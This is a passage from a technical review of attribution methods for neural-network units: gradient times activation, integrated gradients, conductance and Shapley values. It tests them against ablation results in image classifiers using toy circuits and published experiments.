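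So a unit can score zero because another unit would compensate for its loss, as in Circuit A, or because it provides more than enough signal by itself. The gradient is the same in both cases, but the unit is necessary only in the second. This ambiguity may be especially common in confident classifications, because they often involve more evidence than the network needs.

Gradient times activation makes the opposite error, overestimating a unit's effect, when the unit has to exceed a threshold before it affects the output. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the output is max(0, a − 1) and a = 1.1. The output is 0.1, so removing the unit can lower it by at most 0.1. But the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times that maximum. The estimate is too large because it extends the slope at a = 1.1 all the way to a = 0, although the output stops falling at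 a = 1.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients addresses saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced it for pixels. The method starts from a reference input x′, such as a black image, and gradually changes it into the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt,

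where t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual image. With a black reference, the path consists of the same photograph at increasing brightness.

There are two ways to extend this to hidden units. The more direct is to treat the layer's outputs as if they were the input. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, did so for an AlexNet that classifies pictures from a Mars rover. They used zero activity as the reference, because zero is the lowest output of a ReLU unit and suggests that the unit has detected nothing. If a is the list of all outputs in the layer, the score of unit j is

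IG_j = a_j ∫₀¹ ∂s(ta)/∂a_j dt.

Integrated gradients can score the units in a hidden layer. Each unit's score is its activation times the average gradient of the class score with respect to that unit. The average is taken as the whole layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. For example, if the class score is min(1, 2a) and the unit's activation a is 1, the gradient is 2 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half. The average gradient is 1, so the unit's attribution score is also 1, which matches the drop in the class score when the unit is set to zero.

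Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, keeps the path in the space of images. It calculates the integrated gradients of the pixels, but counts only the part that passes through the chosen unit. By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the class score is the sum of its effects through each unit in a layer, so the total can be divided among the units:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂a_j)(∂a_j/∂x_i) dt.

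The sum runs over all pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this equals a simpler expression,

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂a_j)(da_j/dt) dt.

In practice, a computer brightens the image in steps, multiplies the change in the unit's output at each step by the current gradient, and adds up the products. Suppose a unit's output goes from 0 to 2 to 5 over two steps, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0.5 in the second. Its conductance is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Gradient times activation uses only the final values, so it would give 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

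The original implementation of conductance was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images. The simpler formula made conductance practical, but it is still much slower to compute than a single gradient. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a classifier of handwritten digits, conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while gradient times the difference from the reference took 14 seconds. Better batching could reduce the gap.

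Captum, a software library for attribution, computes conductance in 50 steps by default. This takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes per image, which is not dramatically less computation than ablating each of the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet. However, the same passes can also provide scores for all the other layers.

The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" refers to two different methods. Shrikumar and colleagues use it for their version of conductance. In Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation, it refers to a method that measures how much each pixel contributes to one neuron's output. This second method doesn't involve the class score, so it provides no evidence about whether the neuron is necessary for a class.

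### Why the scores can't all match removal

Both versions of integrated gradients have a property called completeness. The scores of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output at the reference:

Σ_j score_j = s(actual) − s(reference).

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. It makes the scores easy to interpret as shares of the output, and it prevents the method from assigning zero to every unit in a saturated layer.

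But completeness also means that the scores can't always match the effects of removing single units. As Shrikumar and colleagues note, the scores for a layer add up to the effect of setting all its units to their reference values, but the scores for a smaller group generally don't add up to the effect of doing the same to that group. Suppose a layer has two units, and each unit's score equals the loss from removing it alone. By completeness, those two losses would add up to the loss from removing both, so the interaction I(a, b) would be zero. If the units do interact, at least one score must differ from the effect of removing that unit.

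With zero as the reference, both units in each circuit rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises only during the first half of this path in Circuit A and only during the second half in Circuit B. In both circuits, each unit's gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so each unit scores 0.5.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Single unit, min(1, 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing one unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
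| Gradient times activation, per unit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, per unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same score to a unit that is necessary to its circuit and to one that isn't. The score is a reasonable way to divide credit, since the two units in each circuit contribute equally to an output of 1, but it doesn't measure whether a unit is necessary. Gradient times activation distinguishes Circuit A from Circuit B, but not from a single saturated unit.

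*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a stricter standard, Sensitivity-n, which a method meets if the scores for every group of n features add up to the effect of removing that group. In Circuit A, Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, and Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. No pair of numbers satisfies both, so a better formula can't solve the problem. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that no attribution method meets the standard exactly for all values of n, and instead measures the correlation between summed scores and removal effects.

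Leino and colleagues don't accept that scores must be complete. They argue that completeness makes sense for attribution, which divides up an output, but not for influence, which measures sensitivity. Even for attribution, they cite work on voting power in which one standard index is complete and another isn't, and the appropriate choice depends on how independently the voters act. Their objection seems right for questions about necessity. Removal effects add up to 0 in Circuit A and 2 in Circuit B, so they aren't complete, and a score that predicts them well can't be complete.

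### The reference input and the path

The reference in integrated gradients has the same role as the replacement value in ablation, and it can affect the result just as much. The unit described earlier always outputs 5, which keeps a rival class's score, max(0, 4 − u), at zero. Ablating the unit to zero causes errors, but ablating it to its mean doesn't.

Attribution scores for this unit's effect on the true class's lead over the rival differ in the same way. Gradient times activation is 0, because small changes in the unit's output around 5 don't affect the lead. Integrated gradients from a reference of zero activity gives a score of 4, because raising the unit's output from 0 to 5 lowers the rival's score from 4 to 0. Conductance is 0, because the unit's output stays at 5 while the image changes from black to the actual photograph. So integrated gradients with a zero reference matches zero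 ablation, and conductance matches mean ablation. Conductance is better here for finding units that carry information about the image.

Conductance has its own problem because its scores depend on the order in which units become active along the path. Suppose unit a responds to a dim image, while unit b responds only to a bright one. In Circuit A, unit a raises the output to 1 before b becomes active, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. In Circuit B, the output stays at 0 until b becomes active, so a scores 0 and b scores 1. The scores differ even though the two units are equally necessary in each circuit. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders.

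A unit can have a high conductance even if its output on the actual image is zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a hidden unit's output can both rise and fall along the path. Suppose it rises from 0 to 2 on dim images while the gradient is 1, then falls back to 0 while the gradient is 0.5. Its conductance is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, but setting it to zero on the actual image would change nothing.

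The usual reference is a black image because it seems to contain no information. But integrated gradients then gives every black pixel a score of zero, which is a problem when the object is itself black, such as a blackbird. In their review of earlier work, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn describe several alternatives, including blurred images, random noise and averaging the results from a black and a white reference. Another proposal uses many training images as references and averages the scores, because plain black and white images are unlike anything in the training data. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual image and the average output on the references.

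Even with real photographs as references, parts of the path are unrealistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a bedroom and one of a ski resort is a double exposure of both. Similarly, scaling a layer's activity up from zero passes through states that no photograph may produce, such as every unit being active at 3% of its normal level. Integrated gradients leaves the network intact, but its scores still depend partly on how the network behaves under distribution shift. Leino and colleagues raise this objection, and their own measure avoids the problem when they average over real images. Gradient times activation also avoids it but can miss saturation.

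### From single images to a class

All these formulas can score a unit on a single image, but necessity for a class concerns many images, so researchers usually average a unit's scores over the images of the class. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues calculate such an average for every combination of unit, output class and true class. By these averages, one unit of their Mars network supported "distant landscape" on pictures of distant landscapes and slightly suppressed "sun" on pictures of the sun.

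A unit's effects on the class score can be averaged over images with their signs or as absolute values. The signed average is zero for a unit that raises the class score on half the images and lowers it equally on the other half. The absolute average is high for that unit, but also for one that consistently lowers the class score. For pruning, Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value for each image before averaging, because the signed changes in loss average out to nearly zero in a trained network, even for units that matter. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a similar score, based on a neuron's weights, that averages over the data first, so positive and negative effects can cancel. For a class score, the signed average is usually more informative, because the direction of the effect matters.

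Neither kind of average reliably predicts the drop in class accuracy. Suppose the network correctly labels all 200 test images of a class, the class leads the next-highest class by 3 on each image, and the attribution scores for that lead are perfectly accurate.

| Unit's contribution to the lead | Signed average | Absolute average | Class accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on ten images, 0 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 points |
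| 0.5 on every image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 on half the images, −2 on the other half | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only the first unit's removal changes any labels, but that unit has the lowest absolute average and the second-highest signed average. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues similarly warn that a unit's average may be diluted if the unit acts strongly on certain images and is inactive on most others.

Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network whose output should be on for five of the 16 possible inputs. Four of the five follow the rule about A and B, and the fifth is an exception. The exception unit's average relevance was about a ninth of the rule unit's. Without the exception unit, the network would still handle 15 of the 16 inputs correctly, but it would fail on one of the five for which the output should be on.

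A researcher can avoid the dilution by counting the correctly labelled images on which the unit's contribution to the lead is larger than the lead itself. In the table, the count is ten for the first unit and zero for the others, which matches the accuracy drops. With real scores the count is only an estimate, because saturation can hide a large contribution and a different rival class may score highest once the unit is removed.

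## Averaging over many removals with the Shapley value

The Shapley value is an attribution score that gives each unit a share of the network's performance. Researchers compute it from ablations instead of gradients, by removing the unit from many versions of the network that already lack other units and averaging the effects. This addresses the main weakness of removing units one at a time, which is that a unit looks unimportant whenever another can replace it, as in Circuit A.

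Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are units and the earnings are accuracy. Let N be the set of all n units, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in S are intact. The value of unit i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets that have the same size as S and leave out unit i. The difference in square brackets is the gain from restoring unit i to a network in which only the units in S work. The formula averages this gain over all subsets of each size, then over all n sizes. Equivalently, we can start with every unit ablated, restore the units one at a time in random order, note how much performance rises when unit i returns, and average over all possible orders.

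The drop from removing unit i alone is the term in the sum where S contains every other unit. Its weight is 1/n, which is less than 0.006% of the total weight in a network of 17,216 units. About half of the total weight falls on networks with more than half of their units removed.

### Four properties

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula by showing that no other has all of the following properties:

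- The units' values add up to the network's performance.
- A unit that never changes performance, whichever other units are intact, has a value of zero.
- Two units that are interchangeable in every subset have the same value.
- If a performance measure is the sum of two others, a unit's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

The first property is a form of completeness. Strictly, the values add up to V(N) − V(∅), where V(∅) is the performance with every unit ablated. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) states it this way. Subtracting V(∅) hardly matters for overall accuracy on ImageNet, because a network that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time. But it can matter for a single class. If the fully ablated network labels every image "zebra", V(∅) for zebras is 100%, so the units' values for zebras add up to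 zero or less.

If the classes are equally large, the last property means that a unit's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual classes. Like the drop in overall accuracy, this average can hide a unit's role in one class, so a study of one class has to use accuracy on that class as V.

### Estimating the values

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 convolutional filters. Testing all 2^17,216 subsets is infeasible, so they combined three shortcuts to estimate the Shapley values. They ablated filters by fixing their outputs at the mean over validation images, although they call this "zeroing out", and did not retrain the network.

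The initial algorithm starts with the intact network, ablates the filters one at a time in random order, and credits each filter with the drop in accuracy that follows its removal. Each filter's average credit over many random orderings is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

The next shortcut is to stop each ordering early. Once a network has lost enough filters, its accuracy is close to zero and further removals can't lower it much. The algorithm therefore stops testing when accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining filters' contributions as zero for that ordering. Most orderings on Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 removals, about 9% of the filters, which cut the computation by roughly nine tenths.

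Early stopping probably changes the Shapley values little, but it shows that a filter's value in this network comes almost entirely from orderings in which it is among the first 9% removed. By the time it is removed, hundreds of other filters are usually fixed at their means, a state that never occurred in training. A filter could therefore score highly because it helps a badly disrupted network, even if the intact network would do equally well without it.

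The third shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most valuable filters and didn't need exact values for the rest. For each filter, their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values, which narrows with more samples. It continues to sample only the filters whose range includes the current 100th-highest estimate. If that estimate is 0.4 points and a filter's range runs from 0 to 0.1, the filter is almost certainly outside the top 100, so the algorithm stops sampling it.

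On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988. Even so, a low estimate mainly shows that a filter is outside the top 100, and is weak evidence that the network doesn't need it.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) applies this estimator to ResNet-18 to decide which filters to freeze so that the network doesn't forget an old task when it learns a new one.

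### Results on Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters by their value for overall accuracy, using half of ImageNet's validation images, and tested removals on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Selection bias can't explain the losses, because the test images were separate. The top 20 filters, 0.1% of the total, are therefore necessary for most of the network's accuracy.

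The random control is weaker than it looks, though, because the top 100 filters lie disproportionately in the early layers, which all later layers depend on, while a random sample comes mostly from later layers. A control group with the same number of filters from each layer would show whether removing these 20 filters does more damage than removing 20 others from the same layers.

For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the share of the class's images that the network labels correctly. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, so that the search would find filters specific to the class. In all four classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 of the remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. One of the critical filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes.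 For dumbbells, one responds to the dumbbell's shape and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

This is good evidence that small, class-specific groups are necessary. But the groups are not a full list of the units necessary for a class, because the exclusion leaves out general units that may also be necessary, like unit 12 in Meyes and colleagues' digit network.

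Ranking filters by Shapley value was more effective at finding critical groups than ranking them by the drop from removing each one alone, or by the size of their weights or responses. Single removals probably did worse partly because filters are redundant, and the coarse measurement may also have contributed. Ghorbani and Zou used only 25 images per class to compute the class-specific values. If they used the same images for single removals, each drop was a multiple of four percentage points, and thousands of filters must have tied at zero. Shapley estimates can separate these tied filters because they average the effects of many removals from weakened networks, where more images are close to being misclassified.

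### The comparison with conductance

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with conductance, the share of integrated gradients that flows through a unit. Besides testing accuracy, they looked for harmful filters in a SqueezeNet that identifies gender from photographs of faces and makes many more errors on Black women. They also looked for filters that make Inception-v3 easy to fool with slightly altered images.

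| Test | Shapley ranking | Conductance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring overall accuracy down to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces without the harmful filters (84.9% with them) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images without the filters that make the network easy to fool (74% with them) | 67% | 53.2% |

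The Shapley ranking did better on every test. The carousel results are the most relevant to necessity for a class, but they come from one class and 25 test images. After ten filters were removed, the network recognised five carousels when the Shapley ranking chose the filters and 16 when the other ranking did. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be over all 1,000 classes.

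A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version of *Neuron Shapley* (2020) called the comparison with conductance unfair because the Shapley values used 25,000 images and conductance only 100, fewer than one per class. Ghorbani and Zou replied that the original work on conductance had used 100 images, and that doubling the number made no significant difference, with accuracy falling to chance after 57 removals instead of 59. They added the carousel comparison, in which both methods use 25 images.

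The same reviewer pointed out that conductance can be computed much faster than the submission implied. The final paper still states that the two methods need about the same amount of computation, with roughly 45 million forward passes for Shapley values and 46 million gradient computations for conductance. The conductance figure seems to reflect a slow implementation. With the simpler formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, 100 images and 50 steps need only about 5,000 forward and backward passes, and all 25,000 images would need only 1.25 million. The same amount of computation would therefore have allowed conductance to be measured on far more images, although the small gain from 100 to 200 images suggests that this might not have helped much.

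The reviewer also considered the rival rankings in the class experiments weak, since one was random and two ignored what later layers do with a filter's output. The final paper addresses this criticism only for carousels. Other researchers had already used Shapley values to decide which units to prune from small networks, so there was earlier work to compare with. In the same year, *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) found that Shapley values outperformed other rankings for pruning when little data was available.

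The design of the comparison favours the Shapley ranking in another way. Ghorbani and Zou computed the ranking by fixing filters at their means and measuring accuracy, and they tested it the same way. Conductance describes how the class score builds up between a reference image and the actual one, and its formula uses neither the filters' means nor accuracy. This advantage is fair if we want to know which filters are necessary under mean replacement, but the results don't show that the Shapley ranking would win by as much with another replacement value.

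Another reviewer found it strange to compute values from random groups and then judge them by removing the top few filters together. Searching directly for filters that do the most damage when removed together, as Zhou and colleagues did with greedy removal, might find more damaging groups, but Ghorbani and Zou did not test such a search.

### Equal scores for replaceable and indispensable units

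Averaging over many removals reveals redundant units, but the average doesn't distinguish a unit that others can replace from one that nothing can replace. For example, Circuit A outputs 1 if at least one unit is active, while Circuit B outputs 1 only if both are. The two units can be restored in only two orders.

| Order | Gain from restoring a, Circuit A | Gain from restoring a, Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
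| a, then b | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unit b has the same values by symmetry, so all four units score 0.5, as they did with integrated gradients, even though only the units in Circuit B are necessary.

The same holds for larger groups. Each of m units has a value of 1/m whether any one of them is enough or all of them are required. If one is enough, only the first unit restored raises the output, and if all are required, only the last one does. A unit with a value of 0.05 could therefore be one of 20 interchangeable units or one of 20 that are all required.

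The Shapley value still has an advantage over single removals here, because duplicates score 0.5 each instead of 0 and are more likely to rank near the top. But the advantage shrinks as the number of duplicates grows. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which turns off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy. This network's Shapley values were closer to zero, although removing its top 30 filters still ruined its performance.

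A Shapley value of zero is also ambiguous. A unit that never affects performance must score zero, but a unit that scores zero may still have a significant role, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers noted. Suppose a class outscores its rivals by 1 − 2|a − b|, where a and b are the outputs of two units. Both units output 1 on every image of the class, and removing a unit sets its output to 0. With both units present or both removed, the lead is 1 and the network labels every image correctly. With only one removed, the lead is −1 and every label is wrong. Restoring a first therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 0%, while restoring it after b raises accuracy from 0% to 100%. The Shapley value of a averages these two changes, so it is zero, even though removing a alone from the intact network makes it mislabel every image of the class.

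Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of units that helps when both are present or both are absent, as an example of an interaction their formula takes into account. The formula includes all the cases, but the gains and losses cancel, so each unit gets the same value as a unit that does nothing.

### Lesions in animals and small networks

Neuroscientists applied Shapley values to lesion experiments long before the work on Inception-v3. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple nervous systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) proposed computing Shapley values from experiments that damage several elements at once.

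Experimenters can rarely make enough combinations of lesions in an animal to calculate Shapley values directly. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment on eight pairs of sensory neurons that guide the roundworm *C. elegans* towards chemicals. The experiment covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and they used a statistical model to predict the rest. One pair of neurons, ASE, was the most important for all four chemicals they report. Another pair, ASH, had a negative Shapley value, which means that on average the worms found the chemicals more easily without it.

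Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used both single-unit removal and Shapley values to analyze a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing the unit they call neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but its Shapley value was the highest of all. They conclude that single lesions give biased results and missed a key contributor. That conclusion is reasonable for contribution, but not for necessity. When all the other units are present, the network plays about as well without neuron 0, so it doesn't need that neuron. The high Shapley value shows that neuron 0 matters when other units are missing.

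Shapley values are more informative about necessity when researchers then remove units based on those values, as Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* They trained classifiers of handwritten digits with 200 hidden units and computed each unit's value by setting units to zero. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 most valuable units reduced accuracy to about chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Within that layer, the 40 units were therefore necessary and sufficient. In networks trained without the penalty, the other 160 units still classified 50% of the digits correctly after the top 40 were removed.

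They also computed values for each digit. Recognizing 9 used the most units, and recognizing 1 used the fewest. This fits the uneven dependence on units that Meyes and colleagues found for the digit 1.

### Adding interactions between pairs

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't reveal redundancy, and suggest analysing pairs. For units a and b and a set S of other intact units, the interaction is

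δ_ab(S) = V(S ∪ {a, b}) − V(S ∪ {a}) − V(S ∪ {b}) + V(S).

δ_ab(S) is negative if the two units together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, a sign of redundancy, and positive if they add more. I(a, b) has the opposite sign because it uses drops in performance. The Shapley interaction index averages δ_ab(S) over all sets S. The circuits have no other units, so the index is −1 for Circuit A and +1 for Circuit B.

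The index also explains why the Shapley values are equal. The Shapley value divides each interaction, redundant or synergistic, equally among its members (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). In Circuit A, each unit adds 1 alone, and adding half of the interaction of −1 gives 0.5. In Circuit B, each unit adds nothing alone, and half of the interaction of +1 also gives 0.5.

The Shapley interaction index lacks completeness, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes. Adding it to the two Shapley values gives 0 for Circuit A and 2 for Circuit B, although both circuits output 1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal's alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, restores completeness by changing the scores of the individual units. For pairs, it gives each unit only the gain from restoring it to a fully ablated network. The two units and their interaction score 1, 1 and −1 in Circuit A, and 0, 0 and +1 in Circuit B, so both sets add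 up to 1.

Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters, too many to estimate all their interactions this way. Restricting the estimate to the top 100 filters leaves only 4,950 pairs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal do something similar for input features, computing interactions only among those with high attribution scores. For filters, this would separate the replaceable from the indispensable within the top 100, but it would miss redundancy with filters that scored too low to be included.

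Averaging over sets can reveal redundancy that removing pairs from the intact network misses. Suppose that any one of three units is enough for an output of 1. Removing any two from the intact network does not change the output, so I(a, b) is zero for every pair. The interaction index is −0.5 for every pair because it also covers the case in which the third unit is missing. It shows that the units overlap, but not how many of them the network can lose. An experimenter would still have to remove all three to find out that the group is necessary.

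## Whether highly scored units matter when they are removed

If an attribution score predicts what a network would lose without a unit, researchers can check it by removing the unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, when they introduced an attribution score called conductance. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance out of 5,484, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted class's pre-softmax score fell. They ablated a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, so its ReLU always output zero. They repeated this with three other attribution scores and ran a similar test on a text sentiment classifier.

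| Score | Correlation with the drop, GoogLeNet | Correlation with the drop, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test favours gradient times activation. Removing one filter while the others work normally is much like measuring a gradient with one large step, which is what gradient times activation estimates. The lead of gradient times activation over conductance is therefore weak evidence that it is the better score. The low correlations for activation and internal influence are more informative, because conductance did much better than either without having such a link to the test.

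They also removed filters in groups. They had to remove an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted label, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten removals. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the label changed for only five images. They don't report this test for gradient times activation or for random filters, so it shows only that conductance beats internal influence.

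These results concern the labels of single images, and different photographs of a zebra may depend on different filters. The average of 3.7 filters per image therefore doesn't mean that a class depends on only a few filters. The experiment also tested only filters with high scores, so it can't show whether filters with low scores are safe to remove.

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran one test on whole classes. They averaged each filter's scores over the images of a class, picked the filters with the highest averages, and trained a simple classifier to tell five classes apart using only those filters. With five filters, accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for internal influence and 46.5% for activation. The test measures how much information the filters carry about the classes, but a network may not need a filter that carries a lot.

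### Scores and losses in vision transformers

In their experiment on vision transformers, Wang and colleagues also chose the units separately for each image, removing one per layer. They scored units jointly by their effect on the probability of the correct label. They tried both setting the chosen units to zero and doubling their outputs.

| Model | Joint score of the chosen units | Change in accuracy, units set to zero | Change in accuracy, units doubled |
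|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.41 | −2.4% | +2.0% |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.66 | −3.8% | +3.1% |
| ViT-L-32 | 1.01 | −5.3% | +5.0% |
| MAE-B-16 | 0.0095 | −26.5% | +7.3% |

Within each model, removing the units chosen by the joint score did more damage than removing those chosen by two other methods. In MAE-B-16, for example, removing units chosen by a method that follows integrated gradients from the input caused a 15.7% loss. But the size of the score is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The chosen units in MAE-B-16 had a joint score about 43 times lower than those in ViT-B-16, yet removing them did 11 times as much damage.

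The formula may be part of the reason. If w_n is the output of the unit chosen in layer n and p is the probability of the correct label, Wang and colleagues define the joint score as

(Σ_n w_n) ∫₀¹ Σ_l ∂p/∂w_l dα,

where α scales all the chosen outputs from zero to their actual values. Integrated gradients would multiply each unit's output by that unit's own gradient, and the results would add up to the change in p. The joint score multiplies the total output by the total gradient instead. Suppose two units output 1 and 3, and p rises by 0.1 for each unit of the first output and doesn't depend on the second. Raising both from zero changes p by 0.1, but the joint score is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The score of 1.01 for ViT-L-32 can't be a change in probability, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The joint score is therefore useful for ranking units within a model, but it doesn't estimate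 what the model would lose.

The gains from doubling also depend on already knowing the correct labels. The method uses each image's label to choose the units, so doubling them pushes the network towards the right answer.

### Choosing units for a whole class

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested attribution on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each feature map in ResNet-50 contributed to the top class score on each of 50,000 images. They then trained a small network to describe these contributions as combinations of recurring patterns, and found the pattern most closely associated with each class. Finally, they removed the feature maps with the largest weights in that pattern, or kept only those.

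Removing 2% of the feature maps greatly reduced accuracy for the class "black widow" and had little effect on other classes. Melander and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on activations instead of contributions. Across classes, using contributions identified feature maps whose removal did more damage, so fewer removals were enough to stop the network recognising a class. The comparison is fair because only the score differed. They used the same images to find the patterns and to test the removals, which may inflate the accuracy losses somewhat, but this applies to both versions. In the vision transformer ViT-B, contributions again did better than activations, though removals were less effective than in ResNet-50.

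In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to find up to 16 units in the last hidden layer that mattered most to the output for a class. For each of those units, they then found up to 16 in the layer before, and they continued backwards through the network in the same way. They tested 50 classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the selected units brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. Keeping only the selected units also preserved much more accuracy than keeping random ones.

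Cao and colleagues also tested whether scores predict the effect of removing a group. For ten units in later layers, they removed random groups of 1 to 50 units from the layer before and measured the change in which image patches activated the later unit most. For single removals, the correlation between score and effect was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation fell as the groups grew. Interactions between units would cause this drop, because adding up scores ignores them. So would a ceiling on the measure, because once all the top patches have changed, removing more units can't increase the measured effect.

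A ranking can identify influential units without identifying necessary ones. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each feature map and ranks the maps by how much of the reconstruction falls within a chosen region. The study computed the ranking from the tail of a single Birman cat and applied it to all the test images of Birmans. With 70% of the maps removed, the average probability of the class was 0.61 when the highest-ranked maps were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. The ranking from one photograph was therefore informative for the whole class. But the network still gave the class a probability of 0.61 without the top 70% of the maps, so it is unlikely to have needed a small group of top-ranked maps.

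### Units that carry information about a class

Researchers also score units by how much information their outputs carry about a class, without looking at the network's output. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with ablation in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101 in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activity. They measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average output on the class and on other classes, without the division that Morcos and colleagues used. For each group, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only that group's outputs, to recognise the class. Then they set those outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

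Probes did best with groups that responded much more strongly or much more weakly to the class than to others, but removing many of these groups had no effect. The largest losses came from removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, fell no more than 60 places in any layer. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and damage because they combined highly active selective units with less active ones.

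Part of the mismatch between probes and ablation comes from units whose low output indicates the class. For example, a probe can learn a lot about bookcases from a unit that responds to almost everything else, but the unit's output on a picture of a bookcase is already low, so setting it to zero there changes little. Removing the unit would affect other pictures more, and the network might start to label them as bookcases. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on pictures of the class itself, so their test would miss this effect, and so would the class accuracy drop.

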